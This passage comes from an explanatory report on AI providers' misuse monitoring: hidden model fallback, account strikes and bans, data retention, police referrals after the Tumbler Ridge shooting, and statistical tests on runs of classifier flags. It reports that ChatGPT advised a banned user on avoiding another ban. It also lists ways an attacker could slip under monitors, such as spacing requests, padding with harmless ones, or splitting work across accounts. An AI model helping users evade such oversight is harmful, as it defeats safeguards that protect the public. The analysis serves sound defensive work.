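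Hidden mistakes are also harder to fix. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly flagged requests so that it can improve its classifiers, but users can't report a flag they don't know about. For the same reason, outsiders couldn't check the low false positive rate. Even if the safeguards altered only three answers in 10,000, anyone working on machine learning had reason to doubt the other answers they received.

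These objections seem stronger than the case for secrecy. The protection works best where a bad answer is hard to recognise, which is also where it can harm innocent users most. They could lose months to a convincing wrong answer, compared with the afternoon they might lose to a visible refusal.

The episode settled the question of notice, but commentators still disagreed about whether the restriction should exist. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong review of the system card, called the secrecy a serious mistake but the restriction legitimate. Anthropic kept the restriction and later added a similar one to Opus 5.5. By September 2026 it listed frontier AI development among the categories with the fewest false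 positives, though it hasn't published the rates. The increase it had warned about may therefore have been brief.

### When a weaker answer is good enough

At launch, Anthropic said that more than 95 percent of Fable sessions involved no fallback and that an answer from Opus was a far better experience than a refusal. This is probably true for most users.

A rough estimate from figures in the system card suggests that fallback recovered most of the score that refusals would have lost on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Mythos 5, the version of the model without Fable's additional safeguards, scored 88 percent, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7 percent. Fable scored 84.3 percent, although 20.9 percent of its attempts switched to Opus partway through. If those attempts had ended in refusals and scored zero, and the others had done as well as Mythos, Fable would have scored about 70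 percent.

The attempts that switched models still seem to have done worse than Opus usually does. Under the same assumption, they scored about 70 percent on average, compared with 82.7 percent for Opus across all tasks. Switching midway may have hurt, but these tasks may also have been harder than average, or Opus's own safeguards may have stopped some attempts. There were only about 93 such attempts, so chance could also explain part of the gap.

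The two models differ more on the hardest part of FrontierCode, a set of programming tasks based on real projects. Fable scored 29.3 percent on that part, and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4 percent. A user who chose Fable for work like this may gain little from an Opus answer.

The handover is also a problem in long tasks. If a classifier interrupts a streaming answer in the API, the fallback model continues from the text Fable has written but doesn't get Fable's private reasoning. It may have to work out why Fable chose its approach, or it may switch to one that Fable had already rejected.

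An agent might spend a night moving a company's payment software to a new database. If it opens an old test file containing an exploit in the second hour and is flagged, Opus does the remaining work. By morning the job may look finished but contain mistakes that Fable would have avoided. With automatic switching off, the work would have paused. That would have wasted the night, but the programmer could have removed the file and continued with Fable. Turning automatic switching off therefore makes the most sense for difficult work that somebody is supervising.

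Fallback answers can confound a controlled study even if they are all good. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether Fable gives different advice to patients who mention drug use, and the mention makes a biology classifier more likely to flag the request. Opus would then write more of the answers in that group, so a difference between the groups might be a difference between the models. The psychologist would have to check which model wrote each answer before drawing any conclusion.

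Tests of a model's ability have a similar problem. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the classifiers flag 20. Fable answers 72 of the other 80 correctly, and Opus answers 10 of the flagged 20. Fable's score is 72 percent if refusals count as failures, 82 percent if Opus's fallback answers count, and 90 percent if the researchers leave out the flagged questions. None of these is Fable's true score on the full test. The 90 percent may be too high or too low, because the flagged questions all come from restricted subjects and may be harder or easier than the rest.

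According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks*, a refusal would typically score zero in a test and look the same as a real failure. The institute's testing software can now stop a test when a refusal occurs, and it records which model produced each answer. Researchers can use these records to report mixed results separately, but they still can't find out what Fable would have answered. Anthropic gave no separate score for Fable 5 on ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form, because its cybersecurity classifiers block the test's central task.

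## How do repeated flags lead to limits on an account?

After repeated flags, a provider can warn the user, apply stricter filters to everything the account sends, block the account's access to its strongest models, suspend the account, or ban it. Anthropic and OpenAI both document measures like these, but neither publishes how many flags lead to each one. The order isn't fixed. OpenAI chooses a response according to the product and how concerned it is, so a serious case can start with a suspension.

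| Measure | Trigger | Human review | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning (Anthropic) | Prompts that seem to break the rules; for API customers, an unpublished threshold for the whole account | Not stated | The user can dispute it by email |
| Stricter filters (Anthropic) | Repeated violations, number unpublished | Not stated | After a period with few or no violations, length unpublished |
| Extra checks on every request (OpenAI) | Many recent requests that look risky, number unpublished | Automated | When recent activity looks less risky and a temporary period ends |
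| Loss of a strong model in Codex (OpenAI, February 2026) | Frequent high-risk cybersecurity work, amount unpublished | Not stated | When the user verifies their identity |
| Loss of cyber-capable models in the API (OpenAI) | Suspicious activity above an unpublished threshold | Yes, before OpenAI restricts a single end user | Apparently after seven days, or sooner on appeal |
| Suspension or hold | "Higher concern" at OpenAI; unusual activity in an organisation at Anthropic | For certain high-risk cases at OpenAI; on request at Anthropic | After a successful review at Anthropic; not stated at OpenAI |
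| Ban | Repeated violations at Anthropic; "higher concern" at OpenAI | For certain high-risk cases at OpenAI; on appeal at Anthropic | Normally only through a successful appeal |

### Warnings and stricter filters

Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that the company warns users when it believes their prompts violate its Usage Policy. For API customers, warnings depend on violations across the whole account. If a hospital ran three applications from one account, flags from all three would count together, so questions from the toxicology team could lead to a warning that also affects the staff who draft discharge letters.

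If violations continue, Anthropic may turn on what it calls enhanced safety filters, which make its detection models more sensitive for that user. It removes them after a period with few or no violations. Anthropic's *Safeguards* help index still listed the article about them in late November 2026, so the filters appear to be current.

Making a classifier more sensitive has the same effect as lowering its threshold. Suppose a classifier normally blocks requests that score 0.8 or more, and a toxicologist's questions usually score about 0.6. If Anthropic lowered the toxicologist's threshold to 0.5 after a few unlucky flags, the classifier would start blocking questions it used to allow. Anthropic doesn't say whether flags that only the stricter filter produces count as new violations. If they do, the toxicologist could keep the stricter filter in place just by continuing to work.

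An account's history may also help its user. Anthropic's help page for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, current in November 2026, says that the company is "factoring in a range of account trust signals" as it refines its safeguards, which it presents as a way to block fewer legitimate requests. Anthropic doesn't list the signals, but they might include the account's age, its record of violations, or proof of identity. The first two would favour established customers over new ones.

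OpenAI has a similar measure for GPT-5.6. It may run an extra safety check because of a request's content, or because the account has recently sent many biology or cybersecurity requests that its automated systems flag as risky. In the second case, the checks may run on every request to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, including those unrelated to either subject. They can also apply across products, so a security engineer who triggers them in Codex may then wait longer for answers in ChatGPT on the same account.

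The checks are temporary, but new risky activity extends them, so OpenAI gives no fixed duration. A user who thinks an answer was wrongly withheld can give it a thumbs-down, but this doesn't immediately lift the checks on the account. OpenAI can apply the checks to an account without having decided that its user did anything wrong.

### Losing the strongest models

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it gave logged-in users access to the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities by default. According to the system card, people who frequently used these abilities for high-risk dual-use work had to verify their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber to keep that access. A penetration tester could have to do this just because they did a lot of ordinary work, without breaking a rule.

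OpenAI continues to monitor users after verifying them, and can withdraw access from those who frequently ask for help with harmful actions, such as stealing passwords or running malware on somebody else's system.

On the API, OpenAI may temporarily cut off access to the models it considers most capable in cybersecurity if suspicious activity in that field passes a threshold. Further requests then return an error. OpenAI invites customers who need access back "before the 7-day period ends" to contact support, which implies that the restriction normally lasts a week. It doesn't explain what happens to a customer who passes the threshold again.

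Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) lists suspending and terminating access among the company's possible responses to violations. Anthropic can also put a whole organisation on hold because of unusual activity. Members whose own accounts are in good standing then lose their access through that organisation, but they can ask the safeguards team to review the hold.

Some bans do not result from flags. Anthropic also bans accounts created from unsupported countries or used in ways that break its terms of service. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, say that people may lose access for circumventing the company's safeguards as well as for breaking its rules. Someone who jailbreaks a model out of curiosity could therefore lose their account even if the model's answer was harmless.

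### How strikes add up

When an account collects strikes, OpenAI may pass the case to experts. According to its system card, the company considers how much harm the account's activity could do and what the user seems to intend. Malicious activity always breaks its rules. For high-risk dual-use work, such as writing exploits, OpenAI says it may act when it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalating towards harm. Strikes alone should therefore not get a penetration tester banned, but they may lead to a demand for identification.

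OpenAI hasn't published how it combines strikes, how much each one counts, or whether they expire. A simple made-up system can still show how such a score behaves. Suppose that each flag adds points according to its severity and that the points lose half their value every seven days:

risk today = the sum, over all past flags, of severity × 0.5^(age in days / 7)

Suppose the company restricts an account at 30 points and a penetration tester gets four one-point flags every day. The score rises quickly at first, then more slowly as old flags fade, and passes 30 on the thirteenth day. A day off brings it down to about 28, but it passes 30 again on the tester's second day back.

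A colleague who gets two flags a day never reaches the limit, because the score levels off at about 21. The two testers may have the same intentions, but one may have more work, or work on older code with more dangerous material. In a system like this, a user whose normal work keeps the score near the limit would move in and out of restriction as long as the work lasted.

A score without decay would be worse for both testers, since anyone who works in security long enough would eventually reach the limit of 30. But decay also helps a patient attacker, who can stay below the limit by spacing out requests. How a company adds up flags is a separate problem from whether a long run of them is good evidence against someone.

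### One user or the whole organisation

Many people use GPT or Claude through another company's product, and OpenAI or Anthropic may see only that company's account. Suppose a business sells a coding assistant built on OpenAI's API to 3,000 programmers, and one of them uses it to attack a hospital. If the requests arrive under one account and nothing distinguishes one programmer from another, OpenAI can't restrict only the attacker.

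OpenAI's remedy is the safety identifier, a code that the business attaches to each end user's requests. If the business supplies one, OpenAI may cut off the attacker without affecting the other 2,999 programmers. Otherwise, it may cut off the whole organisation.

The identifier may also affect whether a restriction comes before or after review. OpenAI says it restricts a single end user "after human review and warnings", but for restrictions in general, it says it may limit access while it reviews the activity. A business without identifiers could therefore lose access for all its customers before the review is finished.

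How well safety identifiers work depends on how the business assigns them. If the coding-assistant company lets the attacker sign up again with a new email address and issues a new identifier, the attacker looks like a new person to OpenAI. The business also has to give each person a separate identifier. If ten people in an office share one login, all ten can lose access because of what one of them did.

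### OpenAI's plan to judge requests instead of accounts

In February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that joining Trusted Access wouldn't suit everyone. It said it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks "in most cases" as it expanded its safeguards. Under that plan, if a programmer made one alarming request, the check would apply to that request and wouldn't interrupt their other work.

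OpenAI carried out part of the plan. The extra checks on GPT-5.6 can apply to a single request, but OpenAI also kept its account-level measures. The same checks can spread to everything an account sends. In November 2026, the API rules still allowed restrictions on users and organisations. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

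Checking each request separately doesn't stop somebody from trying 200 versions of the same one, which is a good reason to judge accounts as well. But even with both checks, a user with many flags can still lose speed or access on harmless requests, which was the original problem with judging accounts.

### What a company needs to keep count

To count flags, a provider has to keep some record of them, but it doesn't have to keep the conversations. For customers with zero data retention, Anthropic normally doesn't store requests and answers, but it keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its Usage Policy. OpenAI's thresholds for suspicious activity in the API also apply to customers with zero data retention, so it must keep some kind of count for them too.

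The number of flags is much less informative than the flagged conversations. Forty cybersecurity flags in one afternoon might come from someone trying 40 versions of one forbidden question, or from an agent that opened the same old test file at 40 steps of a routine job. The scores could look alike, and a reviewer would need the text to tell the two cases apart.

The provider also has to know that the flags came from the same person, which is one reason to require logins, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced abilities. But a login identifies an account, and one person can have several. Proof of identity is stronger evidence, but the GPT-5.3-Codex system card warns that OpenAI's verification vendor could make mistakes and that banned users could return under new identities.

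To detect a skilled attacker, a provider needs to find links between accounts. Anthropic says the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. One account might ask about a company's network, a second about a flaw in its login page, and a third about copying files without setting off an alarm. Each account's history might look fairly innocent. To connect the accounts, Anthropic has to store their conversations long enough to compare them.

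Comparisons like these can also link the accounts of innocent people. If thirty students on a security course send nearly identical requests about the same exercise, they may look like one attacker with thirty accounts. A human reviewer could probably tell from the text of the requests that they came from a class, but only if that text had been saved.

### The conflict with zero data retention

Banks, law firms and hospitals often can't let an outside company store their confidential material. Zero data retention solves that problem but removes the text a provider needs to find patterns across conversations.

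Anthropic first resolved the conflict in favour of monitoring. Since June 9, 2026, it has required customers to let it store requests to its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5 and its successors, for 30 days. Anthropic says its staff can't read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags it, and each access is logged in a record the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires it to be kept.

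A thirty-day retention period is long enough to catch someone who sends hundreds of variations of a prompt in one evening. It may be too short for the slow projects that worry Anthropic most, since Anthropic assumed in its 2025 safeguards report that an amateur weapon-maker would need help over weeks or months. If the early questions don't trigger a classifier, they will have been deleted by the time a later one does.

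Some businesses couldn't accept even 30 days of data retention. Anthropic says its customers generally understood why it wanted the data, but that many, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with that condition. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared Anthropic's rule with a competing offer from OpenAI, which said on August 19 that it could serve its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data.

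*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that under OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, the customer's content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's in a form that only the customer's keys can unlock. Automated systems look for patterns across related conversations. When they find one, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the activity and can use this to decide on enforcement. The customer gets the full alert, but OpenAI's staff see the text only if the customer chooses to share it.

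Anthropic's own answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen login details. The flags go to the customer's own staff to investigate, and the customer can choose to have no human review by Anthropic.

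| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | With Anthropic or the customer's cloud provider | In the customer's own cloud account, if the customer chooses | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys |
| Who may read flagged text | Approved reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
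| Who receives the flag | Anthropic | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets the type and severity |
| Status | In force since June 2026 | Open to eligible organisations by December 2026 | In testing in August 2026, with a rollout planned for September |

In early December 2026, Anthropic's *API and data retention* listed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as one of three data arrangements for the Claude API. One drawback is that customers who use it can't submit new batches of requests for Claude to process later, because batch processing requires Anthropic to store the data for 29 days.

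The two systems differ in who acts on a flag, and Anthropic relies on the customer to do it. A bank that finds an employee misusing Claude has good reason to step in, and its investigators can check whether the employee had permission for the work. But if the customer is a front company for a criminal group, a private alert only warns the criminals that they have been detected. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what Anthropic does if a customer ignores serious flags.

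OpenAI can act on the signal itself, which protects better against a dishonest customer. Its staff may then have to use a category and a severity rating to decide whether to restrict a company. An honest security firm could get a severe rating for an authorised test, and it might have to give OpenAI the confidential text to prove its innocence. If it refused, the restriction might stay.

Neither company has shown outsiders how well its monitoring works under these limits. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that, until OpenAI published a promised technical paper, nobody else could check its claim that it can trace patterns without its staff reading the text. The systems are only for businesses. People with ordinary ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions never had zero data retention, and the companies can review their stored chats when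 something is flagged. Even for businesses, the privacy promises have one exception. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps flagged images for that purpose in every arrangement.

### What a ban leaves undone

A ban closes one account, but the person can open another, and nobody outside the company learns that there was any reason for concern. OpenAI faced both problems after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

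In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected the attacker's ChatGPT account, and human reviewers considered whether to close it and whether to tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. OpenAI banned the account for violating its usage policy but did not contact the police because it had not found what O'Leary called "credible and imminent planning".

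*Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a McGill University memo to the Canadian government, adds that OpenAI's systems had flagged the conversations several times. Employees debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Repeated flags had therefore led to human review and the most severe restriction OpenAI can impose on an account.

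On February 10, 2026, the attacker killed two family members at home, then five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school. The attacker also died. *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (정, 2026), a Korean lawyer's column about the case, reports that 27 people were injured.

OpenAI already had a system for detecting people who return after a ban for violent activity, but according to O'Leary, it discovered the attacker's second ChatGPT account only after the attacker's name became public. The name was apparently enough to find the account once OpenAI had a reason to look. OpenAI gave the account to the police and promised to improve its detection. According to a later investigation described in MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), ChatGPT itself had given the attacker advice on avoiding another ban.

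A ban can make a dangerous person harder to monitor. While the attacker's first account was open, OpenAI knew which conversations to watch. After the ban, the attacker had another account that OpenAI hadn't connected to the earlier flags, so any new warning signs would have looked like the first ones. A ban by itself mostly protects the company's own product from misuse, which is a reason to combine it with some other action when people outside the company are in danger.

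### When OpenAI tells the police

OpenAI had begun to change its rules on contacting the police before it wrote to the Canadian government. O'Leary said the company had worked with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement over several months. The new criteria allow for the possibility that somebody about to commit violence may not discuss the target, method and timing with ChatGPT. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reported that OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 to the police if it discovered the account under the new rules.

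The phrase "if it were discovered today" in O'Leary's letter points to a gap, because a new referral standard doesn't help with old cases unless somebody reviews them again. O'Leary promises better detection of returning users and regular checks on the thresholds of OpenAI's automated systems, but doesn't promise to review earlier bans for violence.

Under pressure from Canadian ministers, the company also agreed to set up direct contacts with Canadian police. According to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026), the ministers had warned that they would legislate if OpenAI didn't improve its safety procedures quickly. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the community for not telling the police.

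On October 30, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline, so readers can't tell how much the new criteria raised the number. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that OpenAI didn't break the figure down. So the announcement doesn't show how many of the people referred were dangerous, or how many had been writing fiction or venting anger.

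OpenAI announced some milder measures at the same time. When a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information the user could misuse. The company is also working on automated ways to intervene when someone seems fixated on hurting others. Like the enhanced filters, these measures use a person's history, but they could take effect well before a ban.

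A looser standard for police referrals can do harm that a looser standard for blocking requests doesn't. If OpenAI wrongly reports someone, police officers may come to their door because of a private conversation, whereas someone whose question ChatGPT wrongly refuses can ask elsewhere. But people can die if OpenAI misses a case, and police can find out things that OpenAI can't, such as whether the person owns a gun. A referral can be reasonable even when the person is probably harmless, as long as officers treat it as a reason to ask questions and not as proof of a crime.

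Anthropic has also made referrals, though much less is publicly known about them. A consultant's blog post, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), reports that the company voluntarily passed two conversations to the police within six weeks. One reportedly included a threat against Anthropic's chief executive. Brinsa found no published threshold for either referral.

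Courts may decide what duty OpenAI had to the people of Tumbler Ridge. Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in April and another 30 in September, and British Columbia sued on September 21. The province wants OpenAI to pay the public costs of the attack and to change how it handles conversations that suggest a risk of violence. The plaintiffs say the safety team recommended telling the police and executives overruled it. OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in the decision.

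The main evidence is still not public. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the provincial attorney general's complaint that OpenAI would not hand over the conversations. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (The Canadian Press, 2026) covers the company's separate challenge to the provincial privacy commissioner's order for documents. Without the conversations, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI applied its old standard badly or whether the standard itself was too strict. It is also unproven that the police could have used what OpenAI knew eight months before the attack to prevent it.

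The Korean lawyer's column argues that a company that looks for dangerous conversations may take on more legal responsibility than one that never looks, because it had the chance to act. If courts agree, companies could respond by reporting more people to the police or by monitoring users less closely. The lawyer recommends that companies settle in advance who makes the decision and on what evidence, and keep a record that nobody can change.

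## How much does a run of flags reveal about a user?

A run of flags is strong evidence of what a user works on, but it is usually only weak evidence that they mean harm. A penetration tester and a criminal may ask for the same exploit, and a classifier that looks for exploits will flag both. The chance that a repeatedly flagged user means harm depends on how often the classifier flags malicious and legitimate users, and on how common each group is.

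### Bayes' rule for an account

Bayes' rule combines these two facts. In its odds form, it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation, such as a malicious user, divided by its probability under another, such as a professional. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't help to tell the two explanations apart.

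Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier flags 20 percent of requests from malicious users, 5 percent from security professionals and 0.05 percent from ordinary users. A malicious user's request is then 400 times as likely to be flagged as an ordinary user's, but only 4 times as likely as a security professional's. It is also slightly less likely to go unflagged than a professional's, with a ratio of 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84.

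Now suppose an account has 10 flags in 100 requests. If the requests are independent, the ratios multiply:

4¹⁰ × (0.80 / 0.95)⁹⁰ ≈ 0.2

The record is therefore about five times likelier from a professional than from a malicious user.

| User | Flags expected in 100 requests | Chance of exactly 10 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 20 | 0.34% |
| Security professional | 5 | 1.7% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | About 1 in 10²⁰ |

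The record rules out an ordinary user. If professionals are 100 times as common as malicious users, the odds favor a professional by 100 to 1 before considering the flags and by about 500 to 1 after.

This result depends heavily on the assumed rates. If the classifier flagged only 2 percent of professionals' requests, a malicious user would be about 117 times as likely as a professional to produce the same record, and the final odds that the user is malicious would be roughly even. A company could estimate the real rate from users whose work it has already verified.

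At the original rates, 14 flags in 100 requests would make the odds that the user is malicious about even, and 15 would make them nearly five to one. These odds assume that the classifier flags all professionals equally often. Suppose instead that one professional in 20 develops exploits all day and gets flags on 20 percent of requests. These people would outnumber malicious users five to one, and their records would look the same. However many flags an account collected, the chance that its user was malicious would never rise above one in six. The flags would show that the user works on exploits, but not whether the user has permission to attack anything.

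Published tests rarely measure how much more often malicious users are flagged than legitimate ones. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes an activation probe that caught 93.1 percent of harmful chunks of agents' work, with a threshold set to flag at most 5 percent of benign sessions. Dividing the two gives a likelihood ratio of about 19. The real ratio for a chunk is probably higher, because the 5 percent limit applies to whole sessions, and a long session gives the probe many chances to raise a false alarm. But the labels only mark harmful requests and harmful help, so the result doesn't show how well the probe separates a security tester from a criminal.

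### What banks and social networks have measured

US banks have monitored customers for signs of crime for decades, and they send suspicious activity reports to the government. *Getting to Effectiveness* is a survey of 19 banks by their trade group, the Bank Policy Institute, which has an interest in lighter rules. In 2017 the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports, or about one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. Together, these figures suggest roughly one inquiry for every 625 alerts. This is only a rough measure of accuracy, because an inquiry doesn't prove guilt and a report can be useful without one.

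According to ABA Banking Journal's *Bank Secrecy Act filings used in most IRS-CI financial crime investigations* (2026), nearly 80 percent of the US tax agency's criminal investigations had main subjects with suspicious activity reports. Most people under investigation can have reports even though most reports lead nowhere. Similarly, an AI company might find long runs of flags on the accounts behind almost every attack it investigates, while most accounts with long runs of flags belong to innocent people.

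Banks also have trouble learning which of their reports were right. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) that law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful the reports are. An AI company probably gets even less feedback, since it seldom finds out what a user did with an answer.

A few violations also seem to be a poor guide to what a person will do next. Meta reported in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (2023) that nearly 80 percent of users with few strikes didn't break its rules again in the next 60 days. The strikes may have deterred some of them, and others may never have meant to break a rule. In a survey described in Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education*, over 44 percent of Instagram respondents said they hadn't known the rule, and over 36 percent said Meta had misunderstood their post.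 People accused of breaking a rule have a reason to give such answers, but Meta took them as a sign that many violations were unintentional.

### Why raw counts punish heavy users

The simplest way to use flags is to count them and restrict an account when it reaches a limit. But the count grows with how much somebody uses the model. At the assumed rates, the expected numbers are:

| User | Requests per month | Expected flags | Flag rate |
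|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, light use | 100 | 0.05 | 0.05% |
| Ordinary, heavy use | 10,000 | 5 | 0.05% |
| Professional, light use | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Professional, heavy use | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| Malicious, light use | 100 | 20 | 20% |

A limit of 10 flags a month would catch nearly all malicious users who send 100 requests. It would also catch the heavy professional after about 200 requests, probably on the first day of the month. The heavy ordinary user would have about a 3 percent chance of reaching the limit in any month, or about one in three over a year. A light user who asks the same kinds of questions would have practically no chance of reaching it.

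*Let Them Steal* (2026) examines this problem in a system that gives each user a suspicion score to detect people copying a model through its answers. None of the four kinds of heavy but innocent user it profiles set off the alarm. The closest was a student cramming for an exam with rapid questions about definitions, whose 95th percentile score was 0.57, just under the limit of 0.6. The simulated sessions had only 50 questions each, so the results are weak evidence about users who send thousands.

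Dividing flags by requests removes the effect of volume, but the resulting rate can still mislead. A new user with one flag in two requests has a rate of 50 percent. An attacker can also hide by adding harmless requests. If the malicious user in the table sent another 9,900 requests for cake recipes, the rate would fall from 20 to about 0.2 percent, far below a professional's. The likelihood ratio has the same weakness, because every unflagged request makes the account look a little more innocent.

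*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tracks what a user has obtained instead of how many flags the user has. Experts first list the components of an attack, such as a fake login page and an email that lures people to it. The system marks each component that appears in the model's answers in any of the user's sessions, and flags the user once enough have appeared. Harmless sessions and repeated requests add no new components. On 336 test scenarios, Magnet caught 75 percent of attacks, while a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6 percent.

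The results imply that about 95 percent of Magnet's flags were right on a test set balanced between attacks and harmless cases. But if one user in 1,000 were assembling an attack, only about 2 percent of flagged users would be doing so. The harmless cases were ordinary ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks. A professional hired to test a company's staff with a fake phishing email needs the same components as a criminal, so Magnet might flag both.

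### Decay and sequential tests

A decaying count lets a user recover from a bad week. It still rises with volume, but a company can correct this by applying the same decay to requests:

recent flag rate = decayed number of flags / decayed number of requests

This follows changes in somebody's work, but it doesn't limit how often innocent users will cross the threshold. If a company runs a statistical test once and wrongly accuses 5 percent of innocent people, it will accuse more of them by running the test after every request, since a single unlucky stretch is enough. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a platform where people rate AI answers, deals with this by checking each user at only five randomly chosen points and allowing each check one-fifth of the total permitted error rate.

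The statistician Abraham Wald developed a method that allows a check after every observation, known as the sequential probability ratio test. It multiplies the likelihood ratios as the requests arrive and compares the result with two limits:

- If the ratio reaches the upper limit, about (1 − *β*) / *α*, the test decides that the user is malicious.
- If it falls to the lower limit, about *β* / (1 − *α*), the test decides that the user is a professional.
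- Otherwise, the test continues.

Here *α* is the chance of wrongly deciding that a professional is malicious, and *β* is the chance of clearing a malicious user. When each explanation gives exact probabilities, this test needs the fewest observations on average (*Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control*, 2026).

Logarithms simplify the arithmetic because they can be added. In the example, a flag adds 1.39 to the score and an unflagged request subtracts 0.17. If both error rates are 1 percent, the limits are about 4.6 and −4.6. The test would take roughly 32 requests on average to identify a malicious user and 48 to clear a professional. The account with 10 flags in 100 requests would have a score of −1.6 if the flags came at even intervals, so the score would still be between the limits. But if the first four requests all produced flags, the score would reach 5.5, and the test would classify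 the user as malicious before the harmless requests arrived.

If professionals are 100 times as common as malicious users, about half of the accusations would be wrong even with a 1 percent error rate. To be 99 percent sure of an accusation, the company would have to raise the upper limit from 99 to about 9,900.

Another weakness is that the test stops once it has cleared somebody. An attacker could send 27 harmless requests, fall below the lower limit, and then begin. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that a stricter test can't solve this by itself if nobody watches after the clearance. A related method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, never clears anyone:

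new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + log likelihood ratio of the latest request)

*Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, explains that the floor at zero stops a series of good results from hiding a later decline. For accounts, it would stop a long harmless history from hiding an attack or a stolen login.

However, a CUSUM test will eventually raise a false alarm about every professional. Its usual guarantee is that false alarms are at least *e*ʰ requests apart on average, where *h* is the limit. With a limit of 4.6, the guaranteed average is only 100 requests. Guaranteeing a million would require a limit of 13.8, which ten flags in a row would just exceed.

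Even these guarantees hold only if the assumed probabilities are right. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) applies a CUSUM test to ships' radio signals to detect impostors. At one setting, genuine ships should in theory have produced at least 21,000 signals between false alarms. In tests at least ten days after the system had learned each ship's signal, they produced about 108. The signals had drifted from those used for calibration, much as a programmer's flag rate might change with a new project.

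Hospitals have had more success with sequential tests, partly because the tests adjust for how ill each patient is. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* compared such a test with official findings on deaths after heart surgery in Massachusetts. Over 83 hospital-years, the test raised six alerts, while the official findings included five cases of unusually high mortality. An AI company could make a similar adjustment by expecting more flags from a known malware analyst than from a history teacher. English hospitals also treat an alert as a reason to investigate. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes a system whose staff assess each alert before notifying the hospital.

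### When ten flags are one event

The calculations so far treat each flag as new evidence, but one cause can produce many flags. This happens when a flagged message stays in the conversation or an agent keeps retrying a blocked step. A classifier that wrongly flags a technical term will probably do so every time, so a toxicologist who uses the term daily will be flagged repeatedly because of the same classifier error.

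Singh's error bound holds even when events are not independent, as long as the chance of the next event, given everything that has happened so far, stays within the limit the test assumes. By the same argument, a sequential test would protect a professional as long as the chance of the next flag never exceeded 5 percent. Once an old exploit is in the conversation, that chance might be 90 percent, which would break the guarantee.

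Suppose all 10 flags in the example came from one file that an agent kept reopening. The account then has one independent flag and 90 unflagged requests. An ordinary user is about as likely to produce that record as a professional is. If ordinary users are 100 times as common as professionals, the odds are nearly 100 to 1 that the account belongs to an ordinary user, a possibility the original calculation ruled out.

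By the same calculation, a professional would be over a million times as likely as a malicious user to produce this record. That ratio is too high, because unflagged requests also come in groups. If the other 90 requests were nine tasks, and the same rates applied to whole tasks, a professional would be only about 1.2 times as likely as a malicious user to produce the record. An ordinary user would still be the most likely owner of the account, but only narrowly.

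A company can reduce the problem by counting repeated flags on the same text once. But if it also counted 200 different wordings of one forbidden question as a single flag, it would lose the best evidence that somebody was trying to get past the filter.

### Evidence of intent

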